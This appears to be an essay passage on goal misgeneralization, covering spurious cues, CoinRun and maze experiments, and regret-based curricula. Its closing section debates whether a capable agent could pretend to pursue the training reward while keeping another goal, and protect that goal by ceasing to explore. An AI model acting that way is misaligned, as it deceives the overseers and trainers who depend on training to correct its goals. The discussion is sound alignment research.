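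DomainBed does not settle whether switching between environments helps. None of the nine methods that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz originally compared is plain environment-switched training, so the methods' similar scores are no evidence either way. When Shi and colleagues ran Fish on DomainBed, it averaged 67.1% against ERM's 67.0%, and it did no better than ERM on Colored MNIST. But they chose the settings by accuracy in the training environments, which favours networks that predict from colour, so this is weak evidence against switching.

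Xu and colleagues suggest that their result may partly explain why ordinary training (ERM) does well without methods that seek invariance. But this explanation works only where training takes large steps in one environment at a time. It can't explain ERM's success on shuffled data, because their own theorem for pooled training implies that ERM will keep the cue there.

### Long stays in one environment

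So far, each turn has lasted one update. If training stays in an environment for longer, the model can learn the local cues before moving on. In the example with strengths 8 and −6, suppose that each phase lasts 20 updates. The first phase multiplies the cue by about 840, from 0.001 to 0.84, while the invariant signal grows only to 0.0027. The next phase shrinks the cue to about two-thirds of its original size, so the long-run trend is still downward. But the model relies heavily on the cue at the end of every phase in which the cue works, so stopping training at that point produces a model that has learned the cue.

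Research on continual learning, in which a model learns tasks one after another, shows this problem in neural networks. In *Continual Feature Selection*, Lesort (2022) calls features "local spurious features" if they predict the label within one task but not over the whole sequence. He made a sequence of ten tasks from CIFAR-10's small photographs, in which a network had to separate one group of classes, mostly vehicles, from another. He added a small coloured square to every training image. Each group had its own colour, and the pair of colours changed with each task. The test images had no squares.

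After one task, the network was almost perfect on images with squares and close to chance on images without them. Training on new colours didn't reliably fix this. At some points in the sequence, the network learned a solution that worked without the squares, but it easily lost it again. The average test accuracy of every method stayed below 70%, whereas a network trained without squares reached 96.73%. This happened even though each task contained the full set of photographs, so the invariant features were always available.

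In both CDSprites and Lesort's tasks, each environment has its own colours, and colour predicts the label perfectly there. On CDSprites, Fish took one step per environment and combined the results, while Lesort's networks trained on each task for whole passes over the data. The opposite outcomes are what we would expect if short turns favour shared features and long turns favour environment-specific ones, but the tasks and methods differ in other ways too, so we can't attribute the outcomes to turn length alone.

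The problem was much milder when some images had no square. When 75% of the images or fewer had squares, simply training on each task in turn was among the best approaches, and the special methods for finding invariant features no longer helped. The images without squares forced the network to learn something other than colour within each task. This is the average-usefulness rule applied to one environment instead of the whole mixture.

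Two common remedies for forgetting have opposite effects on cues. Some methods protect the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Lesort points out that if those weights rely on a cue, protecting them preserves the cue and makes it harder to learn something better. Replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into later training, avoids this because a feature that works only in the current task fails on the old examples. But replay also turns switched training back into something close to pooled training, which removes the oscillation that could have eliminated a cue with a positive average.

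An agent trained on environments in turn could learn different behavior depending on how long it spends in each, how large its updates are and where training stops. A curriculum that chooses environments by regret, meaning how far the agent falls short of the best achievable score, changes how often each environment appears as well as the order.

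## Do the findings carry over to agents and their goals?

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

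A program generates CoinRun's levels, so the agents had trained on many different layouts. This helped them play well in unfamiliar levels but did not train them to pursue the coin rather than the end of the level. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed the coin much less often in the test, and larger shares reduced the misses further.

Even agents that had never trained on such levels missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. The coin therefore influenced their behaviour somewhat, much as shape still has some influence on a classifier whose answers follow colour.

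A maze experiment in the same paper shows that the size of the conflicts matters as well as their number. Agents that had always found cheese in the upper right corner kept going there when the cheese was elsewhere. The experimenters then trained new agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner. Agents relied less on location as the region grew, but they didn't stop until it was quite large, probably because an agent that heads for the corner loses little when the cheese is only a few steps away.

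### One level in a thousand

A level is "separating" if an agent that follows the proxy earns less there than one that follows the intended goal. If a fraction p of the training levels are separating, and a proxy-follower loses the full reward of 1 in each of them and nothing elsewhere, its average loss is p. When one level in a thousand is separating, the average loss is 0.001, so the agent earns 99.9% of the available reward.

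Training that reached the exact optimum would still remove the proxy, because the intended goal is always right and the proxy sometimes isn't. The same is true of a classifier with a perfect invariant feature. But real training stops short of the optimum. If small steering mistakes lose the agent another 0.02 per level, the proxy accounts for less than 5% of its remaining losses.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem from this arithmetic in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They scale rewards so that the score in each level lies between 0 and 1, and assume that training finds some policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose average score is within ε of the best possible. If p is no larger than ε, at least one policy that meets this standard follows the proxy throughout deployment. If a share β of the deployment levels are separating and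 following the proxy can lower the score by more than C in each, this policy loses more than βC on average.

The theorem shows only that training could return such a policy, so experiments are needed to find out whether real training keeps the proxy. The theorem also isn't specific to goals, since a policy that stood still in one level out of a thousand would meet the same standard.

For these, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small maze games with a mouse. They varied the share of separating levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on levels that were nearly all separating. The last column shows roughly how large the share had to be before agents trained on randomly sampled levels pursued the intended goal:

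| Game | Rewarded goal | Proxy | Separating levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | go to the top left corner | cheese anywhere in the maze | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | go to the dish | cheese and dish in different places | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, not 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

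Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy in separating levels, so they had not simply failed to learn the game.

The agents ignored a striking number of counterexamples. Each run in the two cheese games lasted 200 million steps, with 256 games in parallel and an update every 128 steps. If every game used one new level per update, a run covered about 1.6 million levels. A 1% share would be about 16,000 separating levels, which was not enough in Cheese in the Corner. A 0.001% share would be only about 16.

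Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with a 0.1% share gradually stopped following the proxy after the first 200 million steps. At lower shares the extra training helped less, and even 1.5 billion steps of random sampling did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The threshold also depends on how prominent the proxy is. The mouse's view of Cheese on a Dish consists of several grids, and in the main experiments six marked the dish while only one marked the cheese. When a single grid marked the dish, agents trained by random sampling were fairly robust even at small shares. Extra copies of that grid made them much more likely to follow the dish, although the levels and rewards were the same. Similarly, Puli and colleagues' linear classifier relied on its cue because the cue was ten times as large as the perfect feature.

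Pursuing a proxy also doesn't always reduce the agent's reward by 1. In Keys and Chests, collecting unnecessary keys mostly wastes time, and the agents' discount rate reduces the value of a reward by only about 5% if it comes 50 steps later. If a tenth of the levels involved such a delay, the average loss would be about half a percent. In CoinRun, just 2% of levels was enough to bring a large improvement, so the share needed depends on the task.

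### Curricula that look for failures

A curriculum can instead choose levels by regret, which is high in separating levels when the agent follows the proxy. Suppose the agent's regret is 1 in those levels and 0.01 elsewhere because of small mistakes. Choosing levels in proportion to regret would then raise the share of separating levels from 0.1% to about 9%, or from 1% to about 50%. As the agent learned to go to the cheese, its regret in those levels would fall and the curriculum would choose them less often.

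Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods, prioritized level replay and ACCEL. Roughly, prioritized level replay samples new levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores the levels with the highest regret for training. ACCEL also makes edited copies of the stored levels, for example by moving walls or the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could make more separating levels from existing ones but could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one.

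Both methods usually raised the share of separating levels well above the share in the underlying data, and they often prevented goal misgeneralization where random sampling did not. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked at a 1% share, and some worked below that. ACCEL with exact regret values was robust in all three games at every positive share, down to 0.001%. Runs with these methods took about twice as long because estimating regret required playing extra levels.

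Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible score. The experimenters could calculate that score because the mazes were small, but this is impossible in most real tasks. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average score in a level from the best score it has achieved there. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely scored well by chance in the separating levels because these contained few chests. Without a good score on record, the estimated regret was too low, so the curriculum could leave out the levels it needed. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random sampling in Keys and Chests.

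A curriculum also can't store levels it never finds. At a share of 0%, ACCEL failed when its edits could not separate the cheese from the corner, but it worked when an edit could move the cheese to a random place. Someone still has to define a space of levels that includes some where the goal and a proxy conflict, but they don't need to know which proxy the agent will learn.

In the games where Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead trained agents on their lowest-scoring levels, the agents did not learn to play even ordinary levels well. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored levels had walls that cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. No policy can earn anything in such a maze, so a low score there provides no information about the agent's goal. Regret avoids this problem because it is zero when no policy could do better.

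### What low regret guarantees

If the curriculum could always find the levels where the agent's regret is highest, a second theorem from Abdel Sadek and colleagues would rule out goal misgeneralization that substantially lowers the agent's score within the chosen space of levels. Under the theorem, any policy whose worst regret is within ε of the smallest possible scores within ε of the best possible on every mixture of those levels, however rare the separating levels were in the original data.

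The proof relies on the agent being able to see the whole level. One policy could therefore in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε has a regret of at most ε in each level, and so also on average over any mixture of levels. Conversely, a policy that is within ε of the best on every mixture has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

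This supports the claim that training can correct a narrow goal wherever it fails, but not the claim that training leads to a single goal that all environments share, because the perfect policy in the proof may combine a separate best response for each level. Such a policy has zero regret, so minimizing regret would not replace it with one general goal.

The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose some levels require the agent to guess which of two identical doors hides the cheese, so that even the best policy has a worst-case regret of 0.5. Minimax training then provides no incentive to reduce regret below 0.5 in any other level, and a proxy that produces a regret of 0.4 in one of them could survive. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that a refined objective can address this by going on to reduce regret in the remaining levels.

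Another assumption is that the reward in separating levels is correct. These levels are unusual by design, and the designer may not have thought about what to reward in them. If the reward is wrong there, a regret-based curriculum would select those levels and teach the agent the mistake. This hardly affects the invariance argument, which predicts that the agent will pursue whatever training rewards, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use varied training as a safety measure.

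### Where agents differ from classifiers

So far the agents behave much as the classifiers did. But agents learn differently from classifiers in several ways that make a proxy harder to remove.

The most important difference between an agent and a classifier is that the agent's own choices determine what it learns from. Suppose the mouse must choose between the cheese and the dish, only the cheese brings reward, and the mouse chooses the cheese with probability q. A classifier that gives the right label probability q receives a correction proportional to 1 − q under log-loss, because the training data include the right answer. For an agent trained with a basic policy-gradient method, the average correction is q(1 − q), because the agent finds out that the cheese brings reward only when it goes there. Training therefore does little to restore the right action once it has become rare. At q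 = 0.01, the agent's correction is a hundred times weaker than the classifier's.

The mouse experiments used PPO, which is more refined but also learns only from actions the agent has tried. If the agent goes to the dish and doesn't get the reward it expected, its habit of going there can weaken, but it doesn't learn where to go instead. Estimated regret failed in Keys and Chests for the same reason.

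A habit can even prevent an agent from ever reaching a new reward. Suppose someone takes a strong chess program and rewards it only for marching its king unprotected towards enemy pawns. The program has learned to avoid such positions, so it may never collect the reward that would change its behaviour. Defenders of the invariance argument can answer that very capable agents will have to explore a great deal during training to discover clever strategies, and will therefore run into more conflicts. This seems plausible, but the argument then depends on exploration as well as variety.

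Agents also tend to receive reward for a whole sequence of actions. When an agent opens a chest, training strengthens many of the steps that led to it, including picking up the key. This favours proxies that are useful steps towards reward. In the version of Keys and Chests in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained where keys were scarce later collected every key before opening the last chest, even when half of the keys were useless. The paper suggests that they learned this proxy partly because keys come more often than reward. A classifier receives a separate correct answer for each image, so its training has no close equivalent.

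An agent's goal is also harder to determine than the feature a classifier uses. The CoinRun agents had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that predicted future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When the experimenters made the wall permeable, the agent continued to the right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. An actor that shared the critic's proxy would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, so the same training had produced two different proxies in one agent, neither of which was the coin.

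The paper proposes a way to tell whether an agent has a goal at all, by comparing how well its path fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits a fixed routine. In a small gridworld, the method gave a path to the goal's old location a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, and gave about 7% to a path that broke down when the starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for most agents researchers still have to guess a plausible proxy and test it.

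Training scores reward in every environment by definition, which gives the invariance argument some support. But classifiers still rely on cues even though training scores the correct label in every environment, so a feature that is always right isn't necessarily easy to learn. An agent has to base its choices on what it can observe, and the dish experiment shows that a small change in what it observes can decide which goal it learns.

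These experiments also don't distinguish the intended goal from reward itself. Reaching the cheese brings reward in every level, including those that separate the cheese from the proxy. An agent that learns to go to the cheese may care about cheese, reward or something else that occurs with both. The successes of regret-based training are therefore evidence that training on levels where a proxy conflicts with the intended goal can stop an agent from pursuing the proxy, but not that the agent ends up pursuing reward.

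Greater capability could also help the argument because a more capable network may find a single rule that covers all the environments, where one with limited capacity may rely on a collection of local rules. Each new environment lengthens the collection but not the general rule, so any pressure towards simplicity should increasingly favour the general rule. The improvement with longer training in Cheese on a Dish is compatible with this, though longer training also provides more separating levels. However, capable models are also better at recognising their environment, which makes it easier for them to keep a local rule where it works.

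### Learning from fixed data, then acting

Language models are first pretrained to predict a huge and varied collection of text. This is ERM on a fixed dataset, and some alignment researchers argue that it will leave models with false beliefs about cause and effect, however much data they train on.

Suppose people in shorts buy ice cream on 80% of sunny days and 20% of cloudy days, and the data don't record the weather. If half of the days in the data are sunny, a model will learn that someone in shorts buys ice cream 50% of the time. In a town where 90% of the days are sunny, the right figure is 74%. Adding data from that town changes the average only slightly, so the model would remain wrong there unless each example were labeled with its town.

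Mistaking a correlation for a cause is worse when a model acts on it than when it only predicts from it. For example, a model with the goal of selling ice cream might hand out shorts. In the original data, shorts went with ice cream because sunshine led to both, but shorts that the model hands out are no longer a sign of sunshine. An agent can therefore cause the change that makes its cue fail, rather than only encountering it as a classifier does.

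A large network could infer a hidden cause, such as the weather, from other things that vary with it, like sunscreen sales. But several hidden causes may fit a fixed dataset equally well, and the model would need experiments or environment labels to find out which is right. Humans face the same difficulty, and most of us learned our science from books rather than by running experiments. Language models also learn from text full of causal explanations, including the warning that correlation is not causation, so they may be able to reason correctly about the shorts when asked. It is less clear whether they would use this knowledge in all their decisions.

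A model could also learn the true causes and keep the unreliable correlations, since both reduce its training error. Something close to this happens in classifiers, whose features often contain enough information for a good answer even when the last layer relies on an unreliable cue. Later training is then crucial, because fine-tuning might only need to change which parts of its existing knowledge the model relies on, which could take relatively little data. But further training by ERM can just as well replace old cues with new ones that happen to work in the fine-tuning data.

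Last-layer retraining reduced reliance on cues, and so did Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning, but in both cases the experimenters had deliberately collected examples in which the cues failed.

Pretraining also affects how agents explore. A pretrained model may already have learned enough about the intended task to try the right action fairly often, which raises q and speeds up correction. But it may instead start with tendencies so strong that it rarely tries the alternative. The mouse agents were not pretrained and had to learn the maze and the goal together, so they are better evidence of how a proxy can form than of how easily one could be removed from a language model.

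### Can local habits survive in a capable agent?

A commenter on *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* raises a problem that classifiers and mice don't have. A smart agent with some other goal could do as well in training as one that pursues the reward function R, because it can work out what training rewards and act accordingly. Training responds to behaviour, so it would not favour either agent. More environments might then teach an agent exactly what R is without making it want R, and such an agent could behave perfectly even in separating levels.

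Ruthenis replies that this gets the order backwards. Training builds the agent's machinery for inventing new rules of thumb only because that machinery helps achieve R. Whenever the new rules lead away from R, the agent wastes effort and training corrects it. By the time the agent is clever enough to pretend to pursue R, its machinery should already be aimed roughly at R.

The commenter thinks the machinery doesn't need a fixed aim. A local habit, such as looking for a way back to familiar ground whenever the surroundings are strange, could use the machinery when necessary and then continue as before. The machinery would be like a calculator, which is just as useful to an owner with odd goals. A defender could answer that training strengthens the machinery only when the agent uses it for something that earns reward, so it should gradually become tied to that use.

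CoinRun suggests that this answer is too quick. Running to the end of the level earned full reward throughout training, so the agents could improve all their skills while pursuing that proxy. As far as anyone knows, they had no general mechanism for inventing rules, but the same reasoning should apply to an agent that did. Improving a skill through reward ties it to R only if the agent's proxy fails often enough in training.

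The commenter also doubts that training could be diverse enough. Training might need a trillion episodes to identify R, but the agent might settle on a proxy in the first million and later find ways to protect it, for instance by no longer exploring. Constantly changing environments might also prevent any stable goal from forming. The regret-based curricula ease part of the worry about diversity, since they needed far fewer separating levels in the underlying data than random sampling did. But they still need the agent, or something else, to discover that a better score is possible.

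Ruthenis expects greater diversity to bring the learned proxy closer to R, and maps made by Abdel Sadek and colleagues loosely illustrate this. They tested each agent trained on Cheese in the Corner in 122 versions of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was, and mapped where it succeeded. With larger shares of separating levels or better curricula, the agents reached the cheese in more positions, though some still failed at scattered ones. The maps come from one training run per setting, so the details may be accidental. But an agent with a slightly wrong goal would probably fail in some systematic way, whereas scattered failures look more like gaps in a collection of local habits.
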